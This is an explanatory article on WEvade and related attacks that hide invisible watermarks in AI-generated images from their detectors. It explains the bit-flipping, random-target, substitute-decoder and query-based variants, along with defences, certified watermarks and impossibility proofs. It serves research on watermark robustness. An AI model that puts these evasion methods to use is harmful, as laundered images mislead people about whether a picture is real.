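# WEvade: evading learned watermark detectors for AI-generated images

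## How a hidden watermark identifies an AI-generated image

WEvade alters an AI-generated image so that software can no longer detect its hidden watermark, with changes too small for a viewer to notice. In *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content*, first posted in May 2023, Duke University researchers Jiang, Zhang and Gong showed that the method works both for attackers who have the software that reads the watermark and for those who can only submit images to a detector and see the results.

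A company that sells image generation may want to recognise its own output later, when a picture turns up on a news site or in a copyright claim. To do this, it hides a signal in the pixels of every image it generates and keeps a program that can detect it. Gong (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Watermark-based Detection of AI-generated Content*, listed Google, Stability AI and OpenAI among the companies that had deployed such detection by October 2023. Google's system has since been used on more than ten billion images and video frames, according to Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) in *SynthID-Image*.

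Here, "watermarking" means only embedding detectable patterns in AI-generated content, the definition used in *AI Watermarking* (2026), an analysis of policy documents. In policy debates the word can cover other methods too. A visible logo, such as the one OpenAI's DALL-E placed in the bottom right corner of its pictures, is a cruder watermark that anyone can see and edit out. Signed metadata is a record of origin attached to the file, and the main standard for it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. The record is stored separately from the pixels, so it is lost whenever software saves the picture without it, which Gowal and colleagues note often happens by accident. A provider could also keep a copy of everything its model has produced and search the archive, an option that *SoK* (2024), a survey of the field, discusses alongside watermarking.

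Passive detection looks for statistical traces that the generator happened to leave in an image, without adding anything to it. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Stable Signature* that the best passive method they knew of caught half of generated images while wrongly flagging about one real image in a hundred. On a platform that receives a billion images a day, that would mean about ten million false alarms daily. A watermark can do far better because the provider chooses what to look for.

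### Writing and reading the mark

A watermark is a string of *n* bits, and the provider picks one such string, *w*. The encoder writes *w* into an image. The decoder takes any image and returns *n* bits, even if the image has no watermark and the bits are meaningless. The provider therefore compares the decoder's output with *w* and computes the bitwise accuracy, the fraction of positions where the two strings agree. If 27 of 30 bits agree, the bitwise accuracy is 0.9. Intact watermarked images score close to 1, and unmarked images score around 0.5, as two unrelated strings would.

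The encoder can run as a separate step after generation, as Google's does. Fernandez and colleagues instead adjusted the last stage of the image generator so that every picture came out watermarked. In either case, detection needs only the decoder, and WEvade applies to both.

For about three decades, engineers designed watermark encoders and decoders by hand. The method that shipped with Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, splits the picture into frequency bands, divides selected bands into blocks, slightly changes certain frequency coefficients in each block according to the bits of the mark, and converts the result back into pixels. Its mark is the 136-bit text "StableDiffusionV1". The method is fast but fragile. According to the library's PyPI page, *invisible watermark*, it survives added noise and a change of brightness but fails after a crop, a reduction to half size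 or a rotation. The page also says it survives JPEG compression, but Jiang and colleagues got a worse result. On 100 Stable Diffusion images, JPEG at a quality setting of around 80 already reduced the bitwise accuracy to about 0.5. The two results need not conflict, since the damage depends on how heavily the image is compressed.

Learned watermarks replace the hand-made rules with two neural networks. Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, built the first system to train the whole chain at once for this purpose. They started from a known weakness of neural networks: a change to an image too small for people to see can completely alter a network's output. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that if invisible changes can carry that much influence, they can also carry a message. (WEvade turns the same sensitivity back against the decoder.)

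Training runs in a loop. For each picture in a small batch, the program draws a random message, the encoder writes it in, a "noise layer" damages the result, and the decoder tries to read the message from what is left. The program then adjusts both networks to reduce a combined penalty,

$$\mathcal{L}_M + \lambda_I\,\mathcal{L}_I + \lambda_G\,\mathcal{L}_G .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the squared difference between the embedded and decoded messages, and $\mathcal{L}_I$ is the squared difference between the original and marked pictures. The term $\mathcal{L}_G$ comes from a third network trained to distinguish marked pictures from clean ones. It is lower when that network fails. The two weights $\lambda$ set how much visual quality counts relative to readability. After many rounds of training, the encoder produces a pattern of pixel changes that no person specified and that the decoder can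 read despite the damage.

The watermark's robustness comes from the noise layer, in which Zhu and colleagues used blurring, cropping, JPEG compression and two ways of swapping marked pixels back for original ones. Adjusting the encoder during training requires tracing how a small change in its output would affect the decoder's error, and that trace has to pass through the noise layer. JPEG rounds numbers off, which breaks the trace, so Zhu and colleagues trained on smooth imitations of JPEG that delete fine detail. The resulting networks withstood real JPEG as well. According to *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026), this kind of training is still the most common way to achieve robustness, but the need for a smooth imitation limits which kinds of damage training can include. Jiang and colleagues call the procedure adversarial training. Other authors sometimes use that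 name for HiDDeN's third network, which does a different job.

Two years after HiDDeN, Zhang, Benz and colleagues introduced *UDH*, whose encoder creates the watermark without seeing the image. The encoder turns the message, laid out as a grid of black and white squares, into a faint high-frequency pattern, which is then added to the image pixel by pixel. Natural images consist mostly of low-frequency content, so they barely disturb the pattern, and the decoder can pick it out. The learned watermarks that WEvade attacked were HiDDeN, with 30 bits, and UDH, with 256.

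### Why learned marks looked safe

In early 2023, there was a reasonable case for learned watermarks. Developers could retrain a learned scheme with a new kind of damage added to the noise layer, whereas a hand-designed scheme would need a new technique. Zhang and colleagues recovered 91.5% of 256 bits after JPEG compression at quality 50, and essentially all of them after blurring. In March 2023, Fernandez and colleagues reported detecting 84% of generated images after cropping them to a tenth of their content, at a calculated rate of one false alarm per billion clean images. They detected 65% after a combination of cropping, a brightness change and JPEG compression.

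Robustness varied more than those figures suggest. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, HiDDeN's bitwise accuracy under the same JPEG compression was only 63%, or about 19 bits of 30, which is too few for any usable detector to flag the image. Nearly all of this evidence also concerned edits that ordinary users make, mostly the same ones the networks had been trained on. Fernandez and colleagues did list intentional attacks among their evaluations, but the general belief in robustness rested on compression, blurring and cropping, which do not target the decoder's weak points.

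### Detection as a statistical test

The single-tail detector flags every image whose bitwise accuracy exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which the provider sets above 0.5. Jiang and colleagues also propose a double-tail detector, which flags images with suspiciously low bitwise accuracy as well. A lower threshold catches more damaged watermarks but wrongly flags more real photographs, so the provider chooses $\tau$ based on the false positive rate it can tolerate.

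Suppose the provider chose *w* by flipping a fair coin for each bit. Take any unmarked image. Its decoded string has nothing to do with those coin flips, so each bit agrees with *w* with probability 0.5, and the number of matches follows the binomial distribution, the same one that governs the number of heads in *n* tosses. If the detector requires at least *k* matches, the false positive rate is

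$$\mathrm{FPR}(k)=\frac{1}{2^{n}}\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j},$$

where $\binom{n}{j}$ counts the ways of placing *j* matches among *n* positions.

With 30 bits there are $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, equally likely patterns of match and mismatch. Exactly 26 matches can occur in 27,405 ways, 27 matches in 4,060, 28 in 435, 29 in 30, and all 30 in one. These total 31,931 patterns, so a detector requiring at least 26 matches has a false positive rate of $31{,}931/2^{30}$, or about 0.003%. Requiring only 25 adds 142,506 patterns and raises the rate to about 0.016%. Jiang and colleagues aim for at most 0.01%, so the detector must require at least 26 matches. They give the threshold as about 0.83, or 25/30, which an image's score has to exceed.

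| Watermark length | Matches required | As a fraction | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 25 | 0.833 | 0.016% |
| 30 bits | 26 | 0.867 | 0.003% |
| 256 bits | 158 | 0.617 | 0.0107% |
| 256 bits | 159 | 0.621 | 0.0064% |

For a 256-bit watermark and the same target, Jiang and colleagues give a threshold of about 0.613. The exact threshold is slightly higher, since 158 matches just miss the target and 159 meet it, but it is still well below the threshold for 30 bits. Longer watermarks allow a lower threshold because the fraction of bits that match by chance stays closer to one half. The standard deviation of that fraction is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, or about 9 percentage points for 30 bits and about 3 for 256. A 256-bit watermark can therefore be detected reliably with more than a third of its bits wrong, whereas a 30-bit one can have at most four wrong.

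The threshold goes back up when the watermark must also identify whose copy of the model made the image. With 48 bits and a target of one false alarm in a million, Fernandez and colleagues needed 41 matching bits to attribute an image to their model. Giving each of 1,000 users a separate watermark created 1,000 chances of a coincidental match, so the threshold rose to 44.

Jiang and colleagues found that when no one tampers with the images, the test produces almost no false positives or missed detections at any threshold between 0.7 and 0.95 with HiDDeN, and between 0.6 and 0.99 with UDH.

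The formula for the false positive rate holds for any single image when *w* is random, but a working provider draws *w* once and then compares millions of images with it. If the decoder tends to return similar strings for unmarked images, an unlucky *w* will be close to many of them, and the real false positive rate will exceed the calculated one. Fernandez and colleagues found that the bits a HiDDeN decoder returned for clean images were strongly biased and correlated with one another, and they had to add a correction before the binomial formula fit reasonably well. Gowal and colleagues distrust calculated rates, so they measure theirs on large collections of real images. The WEvade paper checked the formula on 100 unmarked images from each of three datasets and found agreement, but 100 images are too few to reveal an error that occurs once in ten thousand. Stable Diffusion's watermark is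 a product name rather than a random string, so for that detector the formula is an approximation whose accuracy depends on which strings the decoder tends to return.

### What an attacker can get hold of

How hard it is to evade such a detector depends on what the attacker can access. With white-box access, the attacker has the decoder and can examine how it works. With black-box access, the attacker can submit images to the detector but sees only whether it classifies each one as AI-generated. With no-box access, the attacker has neither the decoder nor a way to query the detector. *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studies this last setting.

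Even the white-box attacker in the WEvade paper has only the decoder, not *w* or the encoder. An attacker could realistically obtain the decoder. Stable Diffusion's is public, and a provider that builds detection into a phone app or browser plugin gives its decoder to anyone who can take the program apart. A provider that shares the decoder with social media companies has to trust all of them not to leak it. Keeping the decoder on the provider's own servers and offering detection as an online service prevents these leaks, but it gives every user black-box access. An attacker can get the same information more slowly from a platform that blocks AI-generated images, by uploading an image and waiting to see whether it stays up. To limit outsiders to no-box access, a provider has to keep the detector private and let only trusted customers query it, which leaves most people who come across a doubtful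 image unable to check it.

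## How WEvade hides the watermark, and what the experiments found

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the decoder reads the right message from a damaged picture. An attacker who has the decoder can use a similar procedure, but leave the decoder unchanged and adjust the picture's pixels until the decoder reads a wrong message.

Small adjustments to the pixels can be enough to change the decoded bits because there are so many pixels. The decoder computes a number for each bit and rounds it to 0 or 1. Let $g_{ij}$ be the sensitivity of the number for bit *i* to pixel value *j*. A slight change $\delta$ to the picture moves that number by roughly $\sum_j g_{ij}\delta_j$. If no pixel value may change by more than *r*, the largest possible shift is $r\sum_j |g_{ij}|$. A colour picture of 128×128 pixels has 49,152 values, so the sum can be large even when each sensitivity is tiny. The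 attacker has to move several bits at once and cannot give each its largest shift, but 30 bits are few compared with 49,152 values.

### Flipping every bit

The simplest variant, WEvade-W-I, searches for the smallest change to the image that flips every bit the decoder returns. Jiang and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network give a wrong answer.

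If the decoder originally got 29 of 30 bits right, it gets one right after the flip. In general, the image's bitwise accuracy changes from $b$ to $1-b$. If $b$ was above the threshold $\tau$, the new accuracy is below $1-\tau$, which is itself below $\tau$ because $\tau$ is greater than 0.5. The single-tail detector therefore never flags the image.

An unmarked photograph, however, is as unlikely to match one bit of 30 as it is to match 29, so Jiang and colleagues' double-tail detector also flags any image whose bitwise accuracy is below $1-\tau$. A fully flipped watermark always falls below that threshold. Their Theorem 1 states that the flipping variant has an evasion rate of 100% against the single-tail detector and 0% against the double-tail one.

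Adding the second tail doubles the false positive rate at a given threshold, but the threshold has to rise little or not at all to compensate. With 30 bits, flagging images with at least 26 or at most 4 matching bits gives a false positive rate of about 0.006% instead of 0.003%. That is still under the 0.01% target, so the threshold can stay where it was. With 256 bits, the threshold rises from about 0.613 to about 0.621.

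### Aiming for a random string

To pass the double-tail detector, an altered image has to match the provider's watermark *w* on about half its bits, as an unmarked image does. The attacker doesn't know *w*, so the second white-box variant, WEvade-W-II, chooses each bit of a target string $w_t$ at random, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Whatever *w* is, each bit of $w_t$ has an even chance of matching the corresponding bit of *w*, so the two strings match on about half their bits.

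This is the same argument that gave the false positive rate, except that the attacker picks the bits at random instead of the provider. It therefore works even when the provider did not choose its watermark at random, as with Stable Diffusion, which uses its product name.

The program then looks for a change $\delta$ to the watermarked image $I_w$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell\big(D(I_w+\delta),\,w_t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le r,\qquad BA\big(D(I_w+\delta),\,w_t\big)\ge 1-\epsilon .$$

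Here *D* is the decoder, and $\ell$ measures how far its output is from the target string. The program computes $\ell$ from the unrounded numbers because the rounded bits don't show which way to change a pixel. The first constraint limits the change in any pixel value to *r*. The second requires the decoded string to match the target on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of its bits, where *BA* stands for bitwise accuracy. The program repeats the search to find the smallest *r* at which it can satisfy both constraints.

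Jiang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.01. One bit of 30 is 3.3%, so a 30-bit watermark has to match the target exactly. A 256-bit watermark can differ from the target by up to two bits.

Theorems 2 and 3 give a lower bound on the evasion rate, which is proved by counting matching bits. Let *m* be the number of positions where $w_t$ agrees with *w*. Because the attacker chose each bit of $w_t$ uniformly at random, *m* follows the same binomial distribution as the number of matches for an unmarked image. The decoded string differs from $w_t$ in at most $\epsilon n$ positions, and each difference can raise or lower the number of matches with *w* by one. The altered image's number of matches is therefore within $\epsilon n$ of *m*, even if every bit that differs from $w_t$ agrees with *w*.

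It follows that the single-tail detector misses the image whenever *m* is at most $(\tau-\epsilon)n$. If $P(t)$ is the probability that *m* is at most *t*, the evasion rate is at least $P(\lfloor(\tau-\epsilon)n\rfloor)$, where the brackets mean rounding down. The double-tail detector adds an equally likely way to fail at the low end, so the bound becomes

$$2P\big(\lfloor(\tau-\epsilon)n\rfloor\big)-1 .$$

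In the 30-bit example, $\tau$ is 25/30, so $(\tau-\epsilon)n$ is 24.7, which rounds down to 24. The chance of 25 or more matches is about 0.016%. Counting both ends, the attack fails at most 0.032% of the time, so the lower bound on its success rate is about 99.97%. The actual rate is slightly higher because the altered image matches the random string on every bit. The detector flags the image only if the random string has at least 26 or at most 4 matches with *w*, which happens about 0.006% of the time. An unmarked photograph is equally likely to be falsely flagged.

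The provider therefore cannot solve the problem by lowering the threshold. If it lowered $\tau$ to 0.6, the detector would flag images with at least 19 or at most 11 matches. That would flag about 20% of the altered images, along with 20% of real photographs.

The equivalence holds only for bitwise accuracy. The attacker's random bits lack the bias and correlation that Fernandez and colleagues found in HiDDeN's output for clean images. A detector that examined the pattern of bits as well as the number of matches might therefore distinguish attacked images from clean ones, but Jiang and colleagues did not test one.

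### Results with the decoder in hand

The experiments used three image collections: COCO, ImageNet and Conceptual Captions. For each, Jiang and colleagues trained the watermarking networks on 10,000 images and tested the attack on 100 others, all scaled to 128×128 pixels. They compared WEvade with JPEG compression, random noise, blurring, and changes to brightness and contrast. Their main measure was the largest change to any pixel value in an image, averaged over the test images. A score of 0.02 means that this largest change averaged about 5 of the 255 brightness levels.

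Jiang and colleagues tuned each ordinary edit for every detection threshold until its evasion rate was within one percentage point of WEvade's. This gave the edits an advantage, because WEvade ran without knowing the threshold. The edits still had to change the images much more than WEvade did. When the researchers limited the edits to changes no bigger than WEvade's, none of the edited images evaded detection.

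The measured evasion rates were close to the theoretical bound, as expected. Once the decoder returns the random string, the evasion rate follows from counting the strings the detector would flag, even if the attacker had swapped the picture for a completely different one. The theorems don't limit the size of the change, so only the experiments could show that a small one is enough.

### Attacks without the decoder

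In WEvade-B-S, an attacker without the provider's decoder trains a substitute decoder and runs the white-box attack on it, hoping that the result also fools the real detector. This method mostly fails, and its evasion rate fell to zero as the detection threshold decreased.

Theorem 4 gives a lower bound on the evasion rate when the two decoders agree on at least a fraction $\beta$ of their bits with probability at least $\gamma$. The bound is $\gamma P(\lfloor(\tau+\beta-\epsilon-1)n\rfloor)$ for the single-tail detector, and twice that, minus one, for the double-tail detector. If two 30-bit decoders always agreed on 90% of their bits, the double-tail bound would be about 98%. If they agreed on only half, it would be negative and guarantee nothing.

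Separately trained decoders do not agree nearly enough for the attack to transfer. When a change makes the substitute decode incorrectly, the real decoder still recovers most of the original watermark. The theorem also has a gap, because it defines agreement over randomly chosen watermarked images, but the proof applies it to an image the attacker has altered specifically to make one of the decoders fail. Hu and colleagues later had much more success by training many substitutes at once.

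The query variant, WEvade-B-Q, needs no substitute. It builds on *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), a method for attacking classifiers that return only a label. The search starts from an altered copy that the detector already passes, usually a heavily compressed JPEG. It then moves this copy towards the watermarked original, using the detector's yes-or-no results to estimate which direction reduces the damage without triggering detection, and keeps only versions that pass.

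Its evasion rate is therefore 100% by construction, so the outcome to measure is how much damage remains in the image. *AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), a later comparison of detectors, reported a measure of visual difference for this kind of attack because the miss rate was always 1.

WEvade did little damage to the images even when it made only a few queries. The figures below are for HiDDeN on COCO at a threshold of 0.83. WEvade used 30 queries per image, and Jiang and colleagues tuned the other methods to evade detection nearly every time.

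| Method | Average largest change | Brightness levels, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| WEvade, 30 queries | 0.032 | 8 |
| Random noise | 0.109 | 28 |
| JPEG compression | 0.211 | 54 |
| Blurring | 0.395 | 101 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.439 | 112 |

More queries reduced the change to the image further, and most tests allowed 2,000 per image. The attacker has to query the detector again for each new image, so attacking many pictures takes a very large number of queries. This matters less to someone with a single high-profile fake, such as Jiang and colleagues' example of a fabricated picture of Elon Musk dating Mary Barra, the head of General Motors.

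The query variant stops just past the detector's threshold, leaving most of the watermark's bits correct. In a later test, reported in *Decoupling Defense Strategies for Robust Image Watermarking*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran the attack on ten watermarking methods, including their own. With the threshold at 0.75, the average bitwise accuracy ended between 0.71 and 0.74 for every method. A second detector with a lower threshold could still flag such an image, whereas the white-box attack works at any usable threshold. The query variant also has to change the image more as the threshold falls. It needed smaller changes than the white-box attack at a threshold of 0.9, and larger ones at 0.6.

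Jiang and colleagues also tried the query variant on Stable Diffusion's hand-designed watermark, which the decoder read perfectly from all 100 unaltered images. The attack evaded a double-tail detector with a threshold of 0.66 and changed the images much less than JPEG did. But mild JPEG compression destroys this watermark without visibly harming the image, so an attacker would have little need for WEvade. The test mainly shows that the query variant can work even when the decoder isn't a neural network.

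### Training against the attack

Jiang and colleagues tested the obvious defence, which is to include WEvade in the image damage used to train the networks. For each training image, they chose at random between no damage, one of the four ordinary edits and the white-box attack. Evasion rates did not change, as the theorems imply, since the bound does not depend on how the decoder was trained. The attack did need larger changes to the images, and the query variant needed more queries to bring its changes down to a similar size. The changes were still much smaller than those from ordinary edits, and the example images in the paper look intact.

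Training could not rule out the attack because the attacker computes a new change to the image for the finished decoder. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* that such training protects only against the attacks it includes, and that stronger, adaptive attacks still succeed.

The defence also made the watermark harder to read in images nobody had attacked. HiDDeN's average bitwise accuracy fell to about 0.87, or roughly 26 of 30 bits, the minimum for detection in the running example. An average image would barely pass, and a slightly worse one would fail. At a threshold of 0.95, the detector missed nearly every watermarked image. Some images in the query test were probably already close to failing, which would make the attack look more efficient than it was.

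Chen and colleagues found a similar drawback when they trained HiDDeN against a range of attacks. Its accuracy on untouched COCO images was only 0.88, and the white-box attack reduced it to 0.57. Three other learned watermarks fell to about 0.5, but four stayed more accurate. Against those four, the attack often failed to make the decoded bits match its random string within the limit Chen and colleagues set on the size of the change, so the theorems' guarantee did not apply. MBRS, a 30-bit method, kept an accuracy of 0.82, slightly too low for detection at a 0.01% false positive rate. StegaStamp's accuracy was lower, at 0.79, but it uses 64 bits, and at that length a threshold of around 0.75 is enough, so a detector would still catch the average image.

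Their own method, AdvMark, kept 0.98. It mainly retrains the encoder, so watermarked images start further from the point where the decoder's output changes. The query variant still evaded it, but only by damaging the image more.

### How small the changes really are

The largest change to any pixel is a convenient measure, but it favours WEvade, which searches for a change that keeps this number low. Noise and blurring almost always alter at least one pixel badly, and that pixel sets the score for the whole image. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison using the total squared change and an index of structural similarity, and WEvade still performed much better.

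None of these measures directly captures what people see. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a small score may be neither necessary nor sufficient for an image to keep its visual quality. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected human ratings of altered images and concluded that measures based on pixel differences do not track people's judgement. A change of 8 brightness levels can be invisible in foliage but show up as a faint texture in a clear sky. The WEvade paper includes example images but no test with viewers, so its claim that the changes are "imperceptible" rests on the scores and the reader's own judgement of the examples.

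The test images also came from general image collections, not from an AI generator, and there were only 100 per collection. Jiang, Guo and colleagues later tested 1,000 images from each of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E. The query attack again always evaded detection. The white-box attack failed when they restricted it to very small changes, but began to succeed above a certain size. They still used the 30-bit HiDDeN watermark and the 128×128 format.

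A 1024×1024 image has 64 times as many pixels as a 128×128 one, which gives the encoder more room to repeat each bit and the attacker more values to adjust. Watermark length could matter too. Jiang and colleagues found that their improvements to the query method helped a great deal against the 256-bit UDH but hardly at all against HiDDeN, and they suggested that this is because HiDDeN's 30-bit detector is easier to evade.

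Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, found that larger images and longer watermarks did not protect the learned methods they tested. They attacked TrustMark, with 100 bits, and Videoseal, with 256, on 200 images of 1024×1024 pixels, using different attack algorithms from WEvade's. With access to the decoder, they needed a typical change of only about a quarter of one brightness level, roughly the error from rounding pixel values to whole numbers. Both watermarks were also vulnerable to an attack that used 2,000 yes-or-no queries.

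Gesny and Giboulot ran the same comparison on Broken Arrows, a hand-designed watermark from 2008 that depends on a secret key. Even when the attacker had the key, removing the watermark every time took changes about ten times as large as those for the learned watermarks. This suggests that the learned watermarks' weakness comes more from their neural decoders than from the small images and short watermarks of the 2023 experiments. However, passing the image through a network that compresses and rebuilds it damaged Broken Arrows more than it damaged the learned watermarks.

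## What it means for a watermark to be robust

The mixed results for Broken Arrows show that a watermark's robustness depends on the changes it has to survive. Researchers use "robust" to mean that a watermark survives ordinary edits, any change below a stated size, or any change that preserves the picture's quality, and sometimes that it resists forgery. A watermark can have one of these properties and lack the rest.

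### Ordinary edits

In one of the widest tests of ordinary edits, Gowal and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied 30 edits, such as crops, rotations, colour filters, compression and overlaid text, to 10,000 images. They compared SynthID-O, a version of Google's watermark offered to partner companies, with seven competing watermarks, and set each detector to flag 0.1% of unmarked images. SynthID-O's detector caught 99.98% of marked images when the strength of each edit was random, and 99.72% at the harshest settings. The best competitor's detector caught about 91% and 83%.

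Testing a watermark against the harshest setting of each listed edit still covers only the listed edits. Gowal and colleagues distinguish robustness, which they define as an average over everyday edits, from security, which depends on the worst change an attacker could choose. They describe training for the worst case as largely unsolved.

A computed change can affect the decoder far more than random noise of the same size. In the earlier approximation, an attacker who knows the decoder's sensitivities $g_j$ can shift the number for one bit by up to $r\sum_j|g_j|$ without changing any pixel value by more than *r*. Random noise that raises or lowers every value by *r* typically shifts that number by only $r\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}$, because most of its effects cancel. If all 49,152 values of a 128×128 picture matter equally, the attacker's change is $\sqrt{49{,}152}$, or about 222, times as effective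 as the noise. The real advantage is smaller, since some values matter more than others and the attacker has to move many bits at once. Even so, a decoder that passes every noise test can still fail against a much fainter change computed by an attacker.

Hu and colleagues found that heavy random noise almost never hid HiDDeN's watermark from its detector, but changes computed on imitation decoders hid it in more than 85% of images.

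### Every change below a stated size

In 2024, Jiang, Guo and colleagues introduced the first image watermark with certified robustness, meaning a proof that no change below a given size can alter the detector's result. Their method works with any existing decoder. The detector makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, decodes the copies, and uses their median bitwise accuracy as the image's score. They also tried combining the copies bit by bit, but this gave weaker guarantees because it didn't account for correlations between bits.

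The guarantee comes from the noise. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise at each pixel value, and let *R* be the size of the attacker's change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all the values (the ℓ2 norm). The attack shifts every noisy copy by *R*. If *R* is small compared with $\sigma$, the distribution of shifted copies mostly overlaps the original one, so the decoder receives nearly the same mix of inputs and the median cannot move far. The proof shows that the detector will still flag a marked image after any change smaller than *R* if at least a fraction $\Phi(R/\sigma)$ of the original noisy copies reach the detection threshold, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.1$, the value used in the main experiments, the condition works out as follows.

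| Size of change, *R* | Noisy copies that must reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.1% |
| 0.2 | 97.7% |
| 0.3 | 99.87% |

The same condition protects against forgery. If the same share of an unmarked image's noisy copies fall below the threshold, no change smaller than *R* can make the detector flag the image.

Jiang, Guo and colleagues used 10,000 copies per image and required 99.9% confidence. At those settings, the method cannot certify any change larger than about 0.32, because 10,000 samples are too few to measure the small share of failing copies it would have to rule out. Brightening every value in a 128×128 picture by one level out of 255 is already a change of at least 0.87. The guarantee therefore does not cover even this invisible brightening, let alone a crop, a rotation or a one-pixel shift, though the watermark may well survive such changes. More noise would raise the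 limit, but too much makes the decoder misread the watermark.

Below the limit, the certified error rate is the fraction of test images for which the guarantee fails, and it grows with *R*. Jiang, Guo and colleagues plotted this rate as curves that shift with the detection threshold. A lower threshold leaves fewer watermarked images open to watermark removal but more unmarked images open to forgery.

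The noisy copies also helped against changes the proof doesn't cover. At a JPEG quality of 20, the ordinary HiDDeN detector missed a quarter of marked images and the new one missed almost none. WEvade's query attack also had to make larger changes to evade the new detector. But the detector has to decode thousands of noisy copies of each image, though the researchers used only 100 in these tests to save computation. Gowal and colleagues expect decoders to run far more often than encoders, because platforms will check much of what people share online, so this much computation would be a serious obstacle.

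Hu and colleagues later evaded certified versions of HiDDeN and StegaStamp in more than 77% of images. Their changes were larger than the certified size, so this did not contradict the proof, but the images still looked good.

### Every change that preserves quality

People who pass off generated pictures as real care about how the pictures look, which the ℓ2 norm measures poorly. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls a watermark "strong" if an attacker with realistic computing power cannot remove it without noticeably reducing the output's quality. The paper proves that, under two assumptions, no strong watermark can exist, even if the provider keeps the key and the method secret.

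The attack in the proof is a random walk. The attacker makes a small random change to the marked output, keeps the result if it is at least as good as the original, and repeats. After enough steps, the output is almost independent of its starting point, and so of the provider's key. The detector then flags it no more often than it flags an unrelated output, which is the false positive rate. WEvade's random target string works for the same reason. The provider cannot prevent this by marking every good output, because a low false positive rate requires the marked outputs to be a small fraction of the good ones.

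One assumption is that the attacker can judge quality. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues argued that checking an output is no harder than producing it, so a model able to generate good outputs could also grade them. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested this on text in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025). They compared the verdicts of automatic judges with 795 human judgements they had collected of whether an edited passage was as good as the original. The best judge scored 77% on a measure that combines missed and false verdicts, and such errors can build up over hundreds of attack steps.

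Automatic judges have a similar problem with images. Gowal and colleagues found that two watermarks scored well on standard automatic measures of image quality even though human raters often noticed flaws in the marked pictures. The objection is weaker against someone with a single important fake, who can check the picture by eye. It may also weaken over time, since the judges in the text experiment were models from 2024, and Zhang, Edelman and colleagues expected this assumption to become easier to satisfy as models improved.

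The other assumption is that the attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality, and that a long series of them can reach most of the other good outputs. This assumption fails when a prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues pointed out that the provider cannot add a watermark in that case either.

A more serious objection is that the walk may take too long to lose its connection with the starting point. Harel-Canada and colleagues took two answers to the same prompt, edited one up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which answer the edited text came from. Stronger models took over when weaker ones failed, and together they identified the source in all 4,555 tests. This undermines the proof's guarantee in practice, but it doesn't show that the watermark survived. An edited essay can lose the statistical pattern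 that the detector looks for and still keep the subject and structure that reveal its origin.

Removal rates are more direct evidence, but they conflict. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues brought the average detection scores of three text watermarks below the usual cutoff, and GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original texts to the altered ones. A later version of their paper reports that the attack also removed two image watermarks, including the Stable Signature of Fernandez and colleagues. Harel-Canada and colleagues, whose tests included newer text watermarks designed to survive paraphrasing, removed the mark in only 26% of attempts. The rate fell to about 10% when they counted only texts that human reviewers considered as good as the originals. Their figures don't transfer directly to images, but they show that the proof's assumptions are hard to satisfy in practice.

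The definition of quality also gives the attacker a lot of freedom. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues count an attack as successful if it produces a different essay that would earn the same grade. But someone who wants to circulate a particular fabricated scene needs the final picture to show it, which leaves fewer acceptable pictures for the walk to pass through.

*CLUE-MARK* (2024) separately proves that a reliable watermark cannot be both undetectable without the key and perfectly robust. If a watermark is undetectable, images marked with two different keys are equally good to anyone who lacks the keys. A perfectly robust detector would then have to accept one in place of the other, but a reliable detector must reject an image marked with the wrong key.

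Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, proved a limit that needs neither a judge nor a random walk. Their attack, called diffusion purification, buries an image in random noise and then uses an image generator to clean it up. Let $e_0$ be the fraction of marked images that the detector misses after this treatment, and $e_1$ the fraction of unmarked images that it wrongly flags. Then

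$$e_0+e_1\;\ge\;1-\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right),$$

where erf is the Gauss error function and *s* is the distance between the marked and unmarked image distributions, relative to the strength of the noise. If the two are equal, so that *s* is 1, the error rates add up to at least 62%. A detector that never flagged an unmarked image would miss at least 62% of marked ones. If *s* is 4, the minimum is below 5% and the theorem rules out very little.

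The reasoning resembles that behind the certified watermark, where the detector adds noise to drown out the attacker's small change, except that here the attacker adds noise to drown out the provider's small watermark. The theorem does not guarantee that the cleaned picture still resembles the original, and resemblance becomes less likely as the noise gets stronger.

In tests on 100 images, purification made several subtle watermarks hard to detect while changing the pictures little. The chance that a marked image scored higher than an unmarked one fell below 65%, where 50% would be guessing. Purification did not work on Tree-Ring, which alters the picture substantially. Saberi and colleagues instead trained their own classifier to recognise Tree-Ring images and computed changes of at most about 2 brightness levels that misled it. The same changes misled the real detector, reducing the chance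 that a marked image scored higher than an unmarked one to 14%. Attacked images therefore usually scored lower than unmarked ones, so a detector that also flagged unusually low scores might have caught some of them.

### Forgery

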